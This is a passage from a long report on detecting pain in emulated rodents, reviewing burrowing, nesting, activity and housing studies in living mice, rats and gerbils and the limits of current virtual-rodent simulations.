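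Small groups are another possible explanation. Urban and colleagues had 10 or 11 mice per group in the spared-nerve experiments. By the approximate formula used for burrowing, groups of that size have an 80% chance of detecting an SMD of about 1.2, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate decline.

Anxiety tests done much later gave similar results to Urban and colleagues' work. In *Long term inflammatory pain does not impact exploratory behavior and stress coping*, male mice explored two test arenas normally four and six weeks after a CFA injection. However, the researchers found a modest effect when they combined the results of similar studies, so individual experiments may be missing a small but real effect.

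General activity is a much better sign of illness than of pain. Urban and colleagues injected mice with a bacterial substance that makes them feel sick, then put them in an open arena two hours later. The mice moved far less than controls, although they could still run from an experimenter's hand. Mice injected with formalin moved normally in the same arena once they had stopped licking their paws. A large fall in an emulated mouse's activity could therefore suggest something like sickness more than pain, and normal activity wouldn't rule out a sore paw or a damaged nerve.

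### Newer home-cage systems

Surgery produces a clearer fall in activity than most of these lasting injuries. *Refining pain management in mice by comparing multimodal analgesia and NSAID monotherapy* (2024) tracked mice after a craniotomy, an operation that opens the skull. Both males and females moved less in the first 20 hours. Anaesthesia and painkillers without surgery had no such effect, so the operation probably caused the decline. None of the drug combinations prevented it, so the experiment can't show how much of it was due to pain.

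Recent work has focused on making such measurements easier and checking that the equipment doesn't distort them. Campbell, Tolwani and Tolwani (2025), in *Assessment of postoperative analgesic efficacy and animal well-being*, attached small accelerometers to mice and tested whether painkillers alone changed their activity. *Differential Effects of Pregabalin and Morphine on the Sleep–Wake Cycle* (2025) used implanted transmitters to record brain activity in mice with nerve injuries. The injured paws became hypersensitive by the third day whether or not the mice had transmitters, so the implants didn't seem to affect this sign of pain.

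*Suitability of prolonged meloxicam treatment in mice seems limited* (2025) reports that meloxicam, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, had unwanted effects on home-cage behaviour. This is another reason to try any simulated drug on a healthy copy first.

*GrimACE* (Sturman, Schmutz and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that assesses pain and wellbeing at the cage, using more than one kind of measurement. *Challenges and expectations on the use of automated home cage monitoring* (Tremoleda, Brønstad and colleagues, 2026) argues that continuous monitoring could transform welfare checks, partly because newer systems can follow animals living in groups. Urban and colleagues had to house their mice alone, so they couldn't tell whether injury changed how cage-mates behaved together.

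Enthusiasm for home-cage monitoring still exceeds the evidence for it. In *From observation to optimization*, Talbot, Scorrano and colleagues (2026) observe that most researchers consider home-cage data valuable but few can say how valuable, and they propose ways to calculate the benefit. One of them works for Tecniplast, which sells monitoring systems, so they have some commercial interest in being optimistic.

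### Night and day

Mice and rats move mostly in the dark. In Pitzer and colleagues' experiment, the lights were on from 7 am to 7 pm, and the mice ran on their wheels mainly in the seven hours between 9 pm and 4 am.

The timing comes from a clock in the suprachiasmatic nucleus, a pair of small cell clusters in the brain just above where the optic nerves cross. Its cells keep roughly 24-hour time even in constant darkness. Signals from light-sensitive cells in the retina adjust the clock each day to match the outside light. Light also affects behaviour more directly, and a mouse usually becomes less active if the lights come on in the middle of the night.

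Whether researchers see an effect can depend on the time of day they record. Urban and colleagues compared mice hour by hour in the first week and found that those with threads around the nerve moved significantly less than untouched mice from 7 pm to 1 am, the first half of the night. Their night-time activity remained lower for 12 days after injury, but their daytime activity was lower only in the first week, so an experimenter who watched only by day in the second week would have concluded that the mice had recovered.

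The time-to-integrate-to-nest test isn't the only other measure that depends on the hour:

- In a daytime burrowing test, a rat's baseline may depend on how sleepy it is.
- An hour of wheel running at noon has a different baseline from an hour at 10 pm.
- In the grooming transfer test, a check two hours after the oil went on covers much less grooming than one the next morning, after a whole night.

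Researchers can control for time of day by testing every animal at the same hour, or by recording for whole days and comparing each hour with the same hour on earlier days. Whole-day recording can also detect a change in the rhythm itself. Urban and colleagues found that none of the injuries dramatically changed the pattern of the mice's night-time activity, although they had expected pain to disrupt it.

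### What a virtual day needs

A virtual habitat needs a regular schedule of light and dark, such as 12 hours of each. The light has to reach the emulated mouse's eyes, so dimming the picture on a developer's screen isn't enough. The eyes must include the cells that send light signals to the brain's circadian clock. A model built only to recognise shapes might leave these cells out. The emulation must also include the clock itself, which a model of the cortex alone would not.

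Without a working light input, a mouse's clock would drift. If it ran on a 23.7-hour day, the mouse would become active 18 minutes earlier each day, and six hours earlier after 20 days. An observer who tested the mouse at the same hour each day might see its digging rise or fall substantially and mistake this for a change in its wellbeing.

Developers could bypass the eyes and send a day-and-night signal straight to the circadian clock. This might keep the rhythm on time, but it would leave out the direct effect of light on behaviour. The emulated mouse might then be active under bright lights that would keep a living mouse quiet, making its activity harder to compare with recordings from real animals.

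The light schedule must also follow simulated time. If the developers paused the emulation for six hours but left the schedule running, the light cycle would be six hours ahead of the mouse's body clock when the emulation resumed. The clock would need several days to adjust, and poor nests or less running in those days could result from the shift rather than pain.

Runs have to cover several days. Mice need about a week to settle into stable wheel running. Adding three days for a baseline and 12 days to follow a decline as long as the one Urban and colleagues recorded brings the total to 22 days. An emulation running at a hundredth of real speed would take about six years to complete that run. Running an injured copy and a healthy copy side by side would remove the need for a separate baseline, but it would double the computing and save only three simulated days.

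## What living rodents do without soil, burrows or nesting material

A burrowing rodent may care about the loose material, the act of digging or the finished burrow. Developers of a virtual habitat need to know which, because a ready-made tunnel is a fixed object that takes little computation to simulate, while soil that an animal can dig takes a lot. Experiments that provided one of these and withheld another had different results in gerbils and mice.

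### Gerbils with sand or a burrow

Wild Mongolian gerbils depend on their burrows for shelter, food storage and raising young. In ordinary laboratory cages, young gerbils start digging in the corners in long bouts when they are about 24 days old, and adults may spend up to 22% of their active time doing this. *Refinement of gerbil housing and husbandry in the laboratory* (Waiblinger and Konig, 2004) describes how Wiedenmayer investigated the cause in the 1990s. To separate this behaviour from normal digging, he first set a threshold, counting a bout as stereotypic only if it lasted more than 12 seconds, because 99.5% of normal digging bouts in young gerbils lasted less than 6 seconds.

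In experiments published in 1997, Wiedenmayer gave some young gerbils a tank of dry sand and others a plaster burrow, 2 m by 1 m, with two nest chambers and several tunnels. The gerbils with sand could dig whenever they liked but still developed stereotypic digging. The gerbils with the burrow did not, and they also did less normal digging. A cage four times the usual size didn't prevent stereotypic digging. A simplified burrow with a single chamber at the end of a tube did prevent it, but a chamber without the tube did not.

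He proposed that a gerbil is always motivated to retreat into a burrow and starts to dig if it can't find one. If the digging never produces a burrow, the motivation persists and the gerbil keeps digging. The result with sand fits this explanation, since dry sand probably collapses before it forms a tunnel. Diggable ground may still be useful to gerbils, since they don't develop stereotypic digging in semi-natural conditions, and a family living in moist sand built a large network of tunnels and chambers.

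Waiblinger and Konig then tested whether the burrow has to be dark. They gave 12 gerbil families an opaque nest box with an angled tube and eight families transparent boxes with a tube. At 34 days old, the young gerbils with the dark burrow spent 0.13% of the observation time digging stereotypically, compared with 2.96% for those with the transparent one. The tubes also differed in length and shape, but an earlier experiment with matching boxes had found a difference in the same direction. When gerbils could choose, nearly all of them slept and rested in the dark box. They used the transparent one mainly as a toilet and for feeding and storing food.

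These gerbils dug less because their housing was better, so an observer who took any decline in digging as a sign of distress would have been wrong. An emulated gerbil might likewise dig less after its developers added a dark shelter, so they would need to record a new baseline after any such change.

### Mice that had a burrow and kept digging

Mice seem to care more about the digging itself. In *Studies on the motivation for burrowing by laboratory mice*, Sherwin, Haug and colleagues (2004) gave eight mice access to a compartment of peat, in which they built burrows, and later to a second compartment instead. The researchers then destroyed the burrows in one compartment and opened both. The mice spent as long digging as before, even though they could already use an intact burrow, and their digging time did not differ significantly between the two compartments. If mice dug only to obtain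 a burrow, they should have dug much less once both compartments were open.

Sherwin and colleagues concluded that burrowing is a "behavioural need", meaning that burrowing matters to a mouse even when it doesn't need a burrow. Eight mice are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the compartments. The mice might also have been repairing or extending their burrows, in which case they would still have been digging partly for the burrow itself.

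The two sets of experiments don't necessarily conflict. Wiedenmayer's gerbils had either sand or a burrow, while the mice always had peat to dig in. A finished burrow might prevent frustrated scratching in a bare corner but leave an animal still keen to dig in suitable ground. However, the gerbils with a burrow also did less normal digging, so the species may differ too. For an emulated mouse, it is safer to provide both a dark retreat and material to dig.

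In a second experiment, Sherwin and colleagues made five mice work for access to digging material and gradually raised the price of a visit. The mice kept paying. Researchers summarise such results with a demand function, which relates the number of visits to their price. On the usual logarithmic scales, it is often close to a straight line, so that:

visits = constant × price^(−slope)

With a slope of 0.5, doubling the work required for each visit reduces visits by about 29%, while with a slope of zero it makes no difference. A shallow slope therefore suggests that the animal strongly wants what it is working for. Sherwin and colleagues judged from the slope and the area under the curve that the mice were highly motivated to burrow.

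However, mice will also work for much less interesting rewards. In *The motivation of group-housed laboratory mice, Mus musculus, for additional space* (Sherwin, 2004), slopes were between 0.44 and 0.64 when the reward was extra floor space. By the formula above, doubling the work required would reduce visits by only 26–36%. In *The motivation of group-housed laboratory mice to leave an enriched laboratory cage* (Sherwin, 2007), mice housed with companions, nesting material, a shelter and a running wheel still worked to enter an empty cage at every workload tested.

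The mice may therefore have partly wanted somewhere else to go. Jirkof and colleagues add that pressing a lever may itself be rewarding for an animal with little else to do. A stronger test would offer the same mice a compartment of peat and an empty one, with the same number of lever presses required to enter each. If they pressed much more for the compartment with peat, the peat would have to be the reason.

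### Rats with 30 cm of soil

The burrowing tests in pain research last an hour or two and say little about how much a rat digs when it lives with soil. Makowska and Weary (2016), in *The importance of burrowing, climbing and standing upright for laboratory rats*, measured this in female rats. When the rats were about three weeks old, the researchers put 30 of them in groups of five in tall enclosures with 30 cm of soil, ramps, pipes and a hammock. Another 12 lived in pairs in standard cages with wood-chip bedding, a pipe and paper towels. Cameras filmed the rats in soil for 24 hours at each of three ages:

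| Behaviour of rats in the soil enclosures | 3 months old | 13 months old |
|---|---|---|
| Burrowing | About 30 bouts a day | About 30 bouts a day |
| Climbing | 76 bouts a day | 7 bouts a day |
| Standing upright | 178 bouts a day | 73 bouts a day |

The rats spent 20–30 minutes a day burrowing at every age, mostly in the dark phase. They dug even though they already had several tunnels, and they changed the entrances almost daily. Makowska and Weary argue that a behaviour is probably important to an animal if it stays constant while the animal becomes less active. The soil may also have needed regular upkeep, since the researchers watered it every few days to stop the burrows collapsing. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the value of digging from the value of having a burrow.

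The steadiness of burrowing is useful for monitoring pain, whatever the reason for it. Climbing fell by about 90% in ten months in uninjured rats, probably because older rats are weaker and less coordinated. A similar fall in burrowing would have been much more surprising.

The researchers defined burrowing as displacing soil, so the rats in standard cages could not burrow. They also couldn't stand upright, because the cages were 20 cm high and a rat can reach about 22 cm by two and a half months of age. Neither behaviour could therefore have been used to detect pain in these rats.

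At 13 months old, however, the caged rats stretched out parallel to the floor 53 times a day, compared with 6 times for the rats in soil. The caged rats could not stretch upwards, which explains part of the difference, as Makowska and Weary had predicted. But the rats in soil stretched only 13 to 21 times a day even when an estimate of their upright stretches is included. The researchers suggest that the caged rats were also stiff from moving so little. The cameras will have missed some stretching inside the burrows, so the true difference was probably smaller.

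This is one way a poor habitat could produce a false sign of pain. In drug tests, injected acid makes rodents stretch and contract the abdomen, and a trained observer could probably distinguish this from an ordinary stretch with a yawn. Software that recorded only how often an emulated rat lengthened its body might be unable to tell the two apart.

### Less digging without an injury

Uncomfortable housing can reduce burrowing in healthy animals, although the evidence is inconsistent. In *Burrowing and nest building activity in mice after exposure to grid floor*, Gjendal, Lund Ottesen and Olsson (2019) kept female mice on a wire grid for 24 hours and then gave them a filled tube. The mice dug out 21 g less than before. They also lost weight and showed less preference for sugar water, which researchers often interpret as a reduced capacity for pleasure. The drop in digging appeared when the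 test cage contained a cardboard tube but no shelter, so cage furniture seems to affect what the test can detect. The eight-laboratory trial of burrowing in rats used similarly bare test cages.

The same laboratory later repeated the procedure and did not find the effect. The mice dug out about 49 g before their day on the grid and 47 g after it. Three daily injections of salt water, which researchers expected to be stressful, increased digging to 65 g.

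*Gut Microbiota Composition Is Correlated to Grid Floor Induced Stress and Behavior* (Bendtsen, Krych and colleagues, 2012) tested a longer stay on a grid. It compared mice kept on a grid for two weeks with mice on ordinary floors, 28 animals in all, and found no significant difference in burrowing either. But when the researchers hung the mice by their tails, the grid-floor mice stayed motionless for longer, which many laboratories treat as a sign of a depression-like state.

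Burrowing is therefore not a dependable measure of whether housing is comfortable, and an emulated mouse might dig normally even if its floor were unpleasant. If the mouse dug less, its developers should check the floor before concluding that it was injured, because a simulated surface that sent slightly wrong pressure signals to the paws could be equivalent to a grid floor that the mouse could never leave.

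### Bare cages as a source of distress

The clearest evidence that a bare cage can itself harm a mouse comes from metabolic cages, in which researchers collect urine and droppings through a wire floor. Each mouse lives alone without bedding or nesting material. Villiger, Calvet and colleagues (2025), in *Thermoneutral environment improves mouse welfare and reduces stress in metabolic cages*, put transmitters in mice and kept them in these cages for four days. They measured corticosterone, a stress hormone, in urine and recorded how far the mice moved:

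| Conditions in the metabolic cage | Corticosterone in males, compared with the home cage | Distance moved by day, both sexes |
|---|---|---|
| 23 °C, no nest | 6.4 times as high | 543 m |
| 23 °C, with a nest | No significant difference | 39 m |
| 30 °C, no nest | No significant difference | 441 m |

In males, either a nest or a warmer room prevented the rise in the hormone, so cold was probably the main cause of the rise. Females showed no significant change, but their levels were already higher and more variable in the home cage. Males in every group lost weight, so neither the nest nor the warmer room made the cages harmless.

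A nest reduced movement much more than warmth did. Even at 30 °C, mice without a nest moved more than ten times as far during the day as mice with one. That ratio may exaggerate the difference, because a separate measure of activity showed a weaker pattern, but mice with a nest did spend about 90% of the day in it. A nest evidently gives a mouse somewhere to settle as well as a way to keep warm, so heating a virtual habitat would not fully replace simulating nesting material.

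These results suggest that distress doesn't always make an animal less active. An emulated mouse in a bare habitat might roam all day, and the extra movement could hide a drop in activity caused by pain. In a study of 64 mice, those in ordinary cages climbed the bars, reared and repeated purposeless movements more than those in large furnished cages. The mice in furnished cages ran more, but also spent much of their time hidden in deep bedding. Pitzer and colleagues found that mice with an inflamed paw climb less, so an observer who looked only at climbing could mistake the effect of a better cage for a sign of pain.

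Jirkof and colleagues describe a test that comes closer to measuring mood. A rat learns that one signal predicts a reward and another a punishment, and researchers then present a signal halfway between them. Rats in more interesting housing are more likely to respond as if a reward were coming. People in a good mood also tend to interpret ambiguous events favourably, so the researchers treat the rats' response as evidence of a better emotional state. The test needs long training, and adaptations for mice have worked less well.

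Jirkof and colleagues also consider boredom a real and unpleasant state in laboratory rodents, caused by routine and a lack of novelty. If they are right, developers could distress an emulated mouse without simulating any injury, by running it for months in an empty box. A painkiller would probably not help, but new objects, material to dig or a companion might, so improving the habitat should be one of the first responses to unexplained changes in the mouse's behaviour.

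### When housing and pain interact

An animal's housing may also change how much an injury affects it. Jirkof and colleagues report that researchers have used the recovery of burrowing to show the benefits of better housing after surgery. Those experiments used female mice that lived alone or moved to a new environment around the time of an operation. In Pitzer and colleagues' recordings, an inflamed paw had longer-lasting effects in mice used to living in groups.

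A faster recovery of digging in better housing could have several causes. The animals may be in less pain, for instance because they exercise more or because companions reduce their stress. They may be in the same pain but have more reason to dig. Or the housing may affect digging just as much in healthy animals, in which case the effect has nothing to do with the injury.

To separate these, an experiment needs healthy and injured animals in both kinds of housing. Researchers can then calculate the interaction, which is how much the housing changes the effect of the injury:

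interaction = (injured − healthy in rich housing) − (injured − healthy in bare housing)

In an invented example, healthy rats in rich housing dig out 1,000 g and injured ones 700 g, while in bare housing the figures are 200 g and 140 g. Injury reduces digging by 300 g in rich housing and 60 g in bare housing, an interaction of −240 g, but the reduction is 30% in both. The interaction arises because healthy rats in bare housing dig less to begin with, so it can't show by itself that housing changed the pain. To test that, the researchers would also need to give some rats in each kind of housing a painkiller and measure how much of the deficit it removed.

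Developers could run this experiment on identical copies of one emulated rat, which would eliminate the individual differences that make burrowing so variable. But they would have to deliberately injure some of the copies, and preventing such suffering is a main reason for watching emulated animals. Existing experiments on living rodents would be a better place to start.

The interaction also makes recovery harder to interpret. Suppose an emulated mouse stops digging, its developers give it a nest and a dark shelter, and it starts digging again. The old habitat may have been the only reason it stopped, but the mouse could still be injured if better housing eases pain or makes a mouse more willing to dig despite it.

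### Missing what an animal never had

Growing up without a dark burrow did not make gerbils indifferent to one. This is strong evidence against the objection that a rodent raised in a bare cage can't miss soil or a burrow because it has nothing to compare the cage with. In Waiblinger and Konig's first experiment, families had either a dark or a transparent burrow from the day after the pups were born. When the young later had a choice, those raised with transparent burrows stayed in the dark one for an average of 418 seconds per visit, compared with 269 seconds for those raised with dark burrows.

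Breeding rodents in captivity for many generations doesn't necessarily remove the urge to burrow either. Several species of deer mice bred this way still dig the burrows typical of their species, though some deer mouse species don't burrow.

Makowska and Weary's rats provide a more direct test of welfare, because those in standard cages had lived there since they were about three weeks old. *Differences in Anticipatory Behaviour between Rats (Rattus norvegicus)* reports tests of the same rats' sensitivity to rewards at 19 months old. The reasoning is that an animal with few pleasures in daily life reacts more strongly to the prospect of one. Makowska and Weary say the results suggest that the rats in standard cages had poorer welfare, but they also point out that the rats in soil had more companions and regular treats, so the lack of soil may not have been the reason.

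The objection has some merit, though. Jirkof and colleagues caution that an animal's preference for something doesn't prove that it suffers without it. In Waiblinger and Konig's second experiment, gerbils with transparent burrows did far more stereotypic digging than those with dark ones, but levels of the stress hormone cortisol in their droppings did not differ significantly. This is fairly weak evidence that the gerbils were unstressed, because the researchers had separated them from their companions for eight hours to collect the droppings, which is itself stressful and could have hidden a difference.

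The objection may apply even less to an emulated rodent. A copy inherits its original's experience, so a bare virtual habitat would be a sudden loss for an emulation of a rat that had lived in soil. Developers would need to know how the original had lived, and starting the copy in similar surroundings would be a sensible precaution. If the original had come from a bare cage and the copy was content in one, developers would still have no burrowing to monitor for signs of pain.

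## Today's virtual rodents and what their habitats contain

A standard laboratory cage gives a mouse more to do than the simulated worlds that researchers have built for virtual rodents, because the cage at least has bedding to dig in. The simulated worlds have floors, walls and hills, but the researchers mention nothing that a virtual rodent could dig up, tear or carry to a nest. Most of them study how brains control movement, so they didn't need gravel or nesting material.

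### A virtual rat trained by reward

*Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simulated rat body that much later work has used or adapted. The body is based on measurements of laboratory rats and runs in MuJoCo, a program that calculates how jointed bodies move and collide. A controller can move its joints in 38 independent ways, called degrees of freedom. Its skin is cosmetic, and its only touch sensors are in the paws.

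An artificial neural network controlled the body. It received the angles and speeds of the joints, signals for balance and acceleration, contact signals from the paws, and a tiny image, 64 by 64 pixels, from a camera on the head. The researchers trained it by reward on four tasks:

- running along a corridor at a set speed and jumping over gaps
- collecting blue orbs in a maze
- climbing out of a hilly bowl
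- touching an orb with a forepaw, then touching it again 800 milliseconds later, give or take 100.

A single network learned all four tasks. It received no task label, so it had to identify each task from the camera image. The virtual rat ran, jumped, climbed and reared. Its stride frequency when galloping matched a real rat's, although its exact movements differed.

The virtual rat had no hunger, and the orbs were the closest thing to food in its world. Collecting one only added to the reward that the training program was trying to increase. *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze*, a later paper by other researchers, uses the same body in mazes with detours and shortcuts to study how rats might plan routes.

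### A virtual rat trained to imitate

In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) trained controllers to imitate real rats, because rewarding a virtual rat for completing a task doesn't make it move like a real one. They used six cameras to film rats moving freely in a circular arena, and recorded neurons in either the motor cortex or the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region that also helps control movement. Software tracked 23 points on each rat's body and fitted the simulated skeleton to them.

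The controller was trained on 847 five-second clips, or about 70 minutes of behaviour. Fifty times a second, it received the current state of the virtual body and the real rat's postures over the next 20 to 200 milliseconds, then calculated the turning force to apply at each joint. Its reward increased the more closely the virtual body matched the real rat's movements.

The controllers also worked on movements they hadn't been trained on, including rearing, grooming and scratching, so Aldarondo and colleagues could run them on all 607 hours of recordings. The controllers' internal activity predicted the firing of neurons in both brain regions better than any measurement of the rat's movements did. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) reported in *Author Correction* that a software bug had caused them to leave out many usable neurons. Fixing it raised the count from 2,092 to 3,831 but didn't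 change their conclusions.

This is good evidence that the controller, like the rat's motor system, solves the problem of how to move the body into the next posture. But the real rat had already decided what to do. The virtual rat grooms when the recorded rat groomed, although it has no fur to clean. If a recorded rat had scraped at loose bedding, the virtual one could have copied the scraping on a solid floor without displacing any material.

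*MIMIC-MJX* (2025) turned this approach into a faster, more general tool for simulating animals. Its subtitle uses the term "neuromechanical emulation", but the result is simulation by the 2008 roadmap's definitions. In *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics*, Leonardis, Thanawalla and colleagues (2025) used imitation to train a model of one mouse forelimb, with muscles, to reach. A forelimb that moves realistically would help simulate digging, but reaching is the only task they describe.

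### Movement without a recording to follow

An imitating controller needs a recording to follow at every moment. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) introduced a system called SCAMPER that can also generate ratlike movement of its own, after four stages of training:

1. A network learns to imitate recordings of a real rat.
2. A second controller learns to produce the same movements from a short internal code.
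3. Another network learns which codes tend to occur in each posture, so that the system can pick plausible codes at random and keep moving.
4. A final network learns a task by reward. It steers the movements towards a goal or switches to random exploration.

The recordings lasted only an hour and showed a rat walking, rearing, sitting still and grooming in an open arena. SCAMPER learned to trot and gallop, which the recordings didn't show, when the researchers rewarded it for higher speeds. It also learned to find scattered treats by following a simulated scent. It has no sight or hearing.

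SCAMPER's random movement is the closest any of these systems comes to spontaneous behaviour, since no reward or recording prompts it from moment to moment. However, how much the virtual rat moves depends on a noise setting that the researchers control. It travelled about as far as the real rat at low noise and further at high noise. If a virtual rat became less active, the cause might therefore be only a lower noise setting.

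Imitated behaviour can preserve traces of the original animal's surroundings. The real rat lived in an arena with a round wall during the recordings. When the researchers generated movement from an earlier part of the system at low noise, the virtual rat mostly stayed within the same circle, even though its virtual world had no wall. An observer might have mistaken this for reluctance to explore.

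### A model of the spinal cord

Other researchers have copied some of the biology that produces movement. In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026) refined the 2019 body into Rat v2, which also has 38 actuated degrees of freedom, and controlled it with a model of the spinal circuits for walking. The model has two units for each limb, one that bends it and one that extends it. These inhibit each other, which produces a stepping rhythm. Connections modelled on identified types of spinal neuron coordinate the four limbs.

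The researchers kept the connections that generate the rhythm fixed and trained the parts that handle sensation and muscle control by rewarding the model for matching a target speed. The model learned to stand, walk, trot and bound without imitating any recordings. When they silenced two types of neuron, V0v and V0d, it bounded at a speed where it would normally trot. Living mice without these neurons also bound.

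For walking, this is a step towards emulation, because some of the model's internal causes correspond to those in a real animal, and removing one has a similar effect in both. But the motive to walk comes from outside. The model converts a target speed into a command from the brainstem:

command = *w* × target speed + *b*, limited to between 0 and 1

The researchers set *w* and *b* to match the range of speeds they wanted, and they also set the target speed. In a living rat, the corresponding command depends on activity elsewhere in the brain, which can reflect hunger, fear or pain. If this virtual rat slows down, either somebody has lowered the target speed or its walking circuit, its body or the ground has changed.

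### A proposed digital mouse

Several groups have also built simulated mouse bodies. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of movement models, describes one that has a whole skeleton, with muscles in the upper limbs. According to Bhattasali and colleagues, another has muscles throughout the body and simulated feedback from muscles, tendons and skin, and researchers have made it trot at fixed speeds.

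In *Mus siliconus*, a position paper, Oota, Yokota and Mori (2026) propose a more complete "digital twin" of the mouse but report no working simulation of the whole. Other researchers have built some of the components separately, including an anatomical atlas that combines X-ray scans with photographs of tissue sections, and a whole-body model of the mouse's muscles and bones. Oota and colleagues want to connect such a body to simplified model neurons and a detailed sense of touch that includes the whiskers. They also suggest that reward-based learning could later adapt the mouse's behaviour.

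Their simplest formula for touch is useful for seeing what a sense of pain would require:

signal = *k* × (force − threshold), or zero if the force is below the threshold

Here *k* is the sensitivity of the receptor. If the threshold were 10 units, a touch of 6 units would produce no signal. If inflammation lowered the threshold to 2, the same touch would produce a signal of 4*k*, and a simulated mouse might pull its paw away, as an animal with allodynia does. But when nothing touches the paw, the force is zero, so there is no signal even if the paw is inflamed. This formula could therefore reproduce a positive von Frey test but not spontaneous pain.

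The proposal also includes a more general formula that allows for other changes in a receptor's state. Developers could use this to make an inflamed paw send signals at rest, although Oota and colleagues don't suggest doing so. The brain would still need circuits that made those signals unpleasant. The proposed model neurons have only two variables each, for excitation and recovery, and include no opioid receptors for a simulated dose of morphine to act on.

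### What the virtual rodents can't sense

| System | Source of the behaviour | Senses | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merel and colleagues | Reward on four tasks | Joints, balance, paw contact, vision | Corridor with gaps, maze, hilly bowl, open field with orbs |
| Aldarondo and colleagues | Imitation of recorded rats | Joints, acceleration, force | Simulated floor |
| SCAMPER | Imitation, then reward for speed, rearing or foraging | Joints, balance, paw contact, simple scent | Open arena with treats |
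| Bhattasali and colleagues | Spinal circuit model, partly fitted by reward | Joints, balance, paw force, camera with depth | Flat ground, with bumpy terrain as a test |
| Oota and colleagues (proposal) | Simplified neurons, perhaps with reward learning | Joints and muscles, touch from skin and whiskers | Not specified in detail |

None of these systems senses temperature, so none could feel the cold that gives living mice a reason to build nests.

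Tissue damage is also missing. A force sensor in a simulated paw gives the same reading whether or not the paw is supposed to be inflamed. Developers could weaken a joint to make the virtual rat limp, but this would simulate a movement problem.

These worlds have no day or night either. The cameras could detect a change in light, but the researchers don't report varying it, and none of the controllers includes a circadian clock. The simulations are also short. Aldarondo and colleagues ran theirs in 50-second pieces, and the 22 days suggested earlier for recording a baseline and a slow recovery would take about 38,000 of them.

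These gaps are typical of the field. Wang-Chen and Ramdya report that most simulated bodies consist of rigid parts and lack detailed sense organs. They argue that the level of detail should suit the research question. A leg made of plain cylinders may be good enough for studying walking, but studies of grooming may need an accurate body shape, and studies of grip may need accurate paws. By that standard, a body designed for walking on flat ground might be inadequate for shredding cotton or carrying it to a nest, even if the habitat contained cotton.

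### Imitated and motivated digging

Developers could add gravel to any of these worlds and train a virtual rat to dig in it, by rewarding digging or by having it imitate animals that dug. If it later dug less, they should check whether the recordings it was following, the settings, the body or the controller had changed. Even small changes to the body can matter. When Aldarondo and colleagues changed the virtual rat's total mass or the relative mass of its head, imitation often got worse, even though they trained controllers for the altered bodies.

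A virtual rodent might also dig or build a nest without being rewarded for doing so. A virtual mouse rewarded for keeping its body at 37 °C might learn to build a nest to stay warm. Researchers have already trained virtual zebrafish with a general internal motivation instead of rewards for particular tasks. A rodent trained this way might dig because moving gravel was new to it, and dig less as the gravel became familiar. In both cases the behaviour would be more flexible than imitation. A decline could reflect something real about the system's situation, such as a warmer habitat, but it wouldn't indicate pain if nothing in the system corresponded to pain.

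Engineers could, for instance, subtract reward whenever the virtual rat put weight on an injured paw. With enough training, the rat would probably dig less after an injury, and digging might recover if they removed the penalty. This closely resembles the trade-off that a living rat seems to make between the pain of digging and its motivation to dig. However, the engineers would have chosen the size of the penalty, so they would learn little from the decline that they couldn't learn from their own settings. Measuring how much the rat dug also wouldn't show whether such a penalty could itself be bad for the system.

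An emulated rodent would be different only if its developers had copied, in working order, the pathways that carry signals of tissue damage and make them unpleasant, the circuits that make digging rewarding, and the circuits that register the state of the body, including its temperature and tiredness. If they copied only the motor cortex and striatum and supplied the goals from outside, they would have a more biological version of the 2024 virtual rat, and it would still dig only because someone else had decided it should.

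Even a complete copy of the brain would need a substitute for the spinal cord, and a trained model like the one that drives Rat v2 is an obvious candidate. But Bhattasali and colleagues caution that training finds plausible settings for the sensory and muscle-control parts of their model, and that other settings might work as well. They fitted these parts to a healthy body walking on flat ground. If signals from an injured paw passed through them, the brain might receive something quite unlike what a living rat's brain receives. The animal's suffering and digging could then both differ from a living rat's in ways that walking tests wouldn't reveal.

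### Training on injured animals

The best reply to this argument is that a virtual rodent could learn the decline in burrowing from injured animals. Developers could film rats at a burrowing tube before and after a CFA injection and train a controller on both sets of recordings. A system like SCAMPER, which generates movement without following a recording, could then dig less whenever they switched it to "injured". If the recordings included rats given ibuprofen or morphine, it might also reproduce the recovery in burrowing. It would then show both results that Zhang and colleagues ask for in living animals.

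Such a model could be useful, for example for testing software that recognises pain in videos. But its behaviour wouldn't be evidence that it was in pain, because the developers trained it to dig less and it would do so whether or not anything in it corresponded to pain. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes the point precisely:

odds of pain after seeing the decline = odds before × (chance of the decline if in pain ÷ chance of the decline if not)

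For living rats, the earlier burrowing figures give a rough value for the fraction in brackets. About 76% of injured rats and 24% of healthy ones fall below the halfway cut-off, so poor digging multiplies the odds that a rat is injured by about three. A controller trained to dig less when switched to "injured" will almost certainly do so whether or not it is in pain, so the fraction is about 1 and the decline doesn't change the odds.

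The 2024 controller's internal activity resembled activity in two brain regions that control movement in real animals, so the match might go deeper than behaviour. But the controller received the next posture from a recording, so the resemblance suggests that similar calculations turn a goal into movement. Pain reduces burrowing at least partly by changing whether the animal starts to dig, which the comparison didn't test. If a controller trained only on movement also developed activity resembling that of the brain's pain circuits, that would be more interesting evidence, but it would come from the activity and not from the digging.

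The same problem could affect a real emulation. Its developers will have to estimate many quantities they can't measure, and they might be tempted to adjust these until an injured copy dug about a third less, as living rats do after a CFA injection, so the decline would be one of their assumptions. Wang-Chen and Ramdya's general advice is that modellers may freely tune purely technical settings, such as the length of a time step, but shouldn't tune quantities that stand for something biological, such as neural connections, just to improve the simulation.

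Developers could avoid the problem by building and adjusting the emulation without any recordings of injured or sick animals. If the finished emulation then dug less when its simulated paw was inflamed, and dug normally again after a simulated painkiller, the developers would not have built those results in. To attribute the results to the copied circuits, they would also have to show that the simulated body and gravel were working properly. Existing virtual rodents could help with this, because developers can use a controller that imitates a healthy rat's scraping to test whether simulated gravel moves as it should.

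## Simulating gravel, sand and nesting fibres

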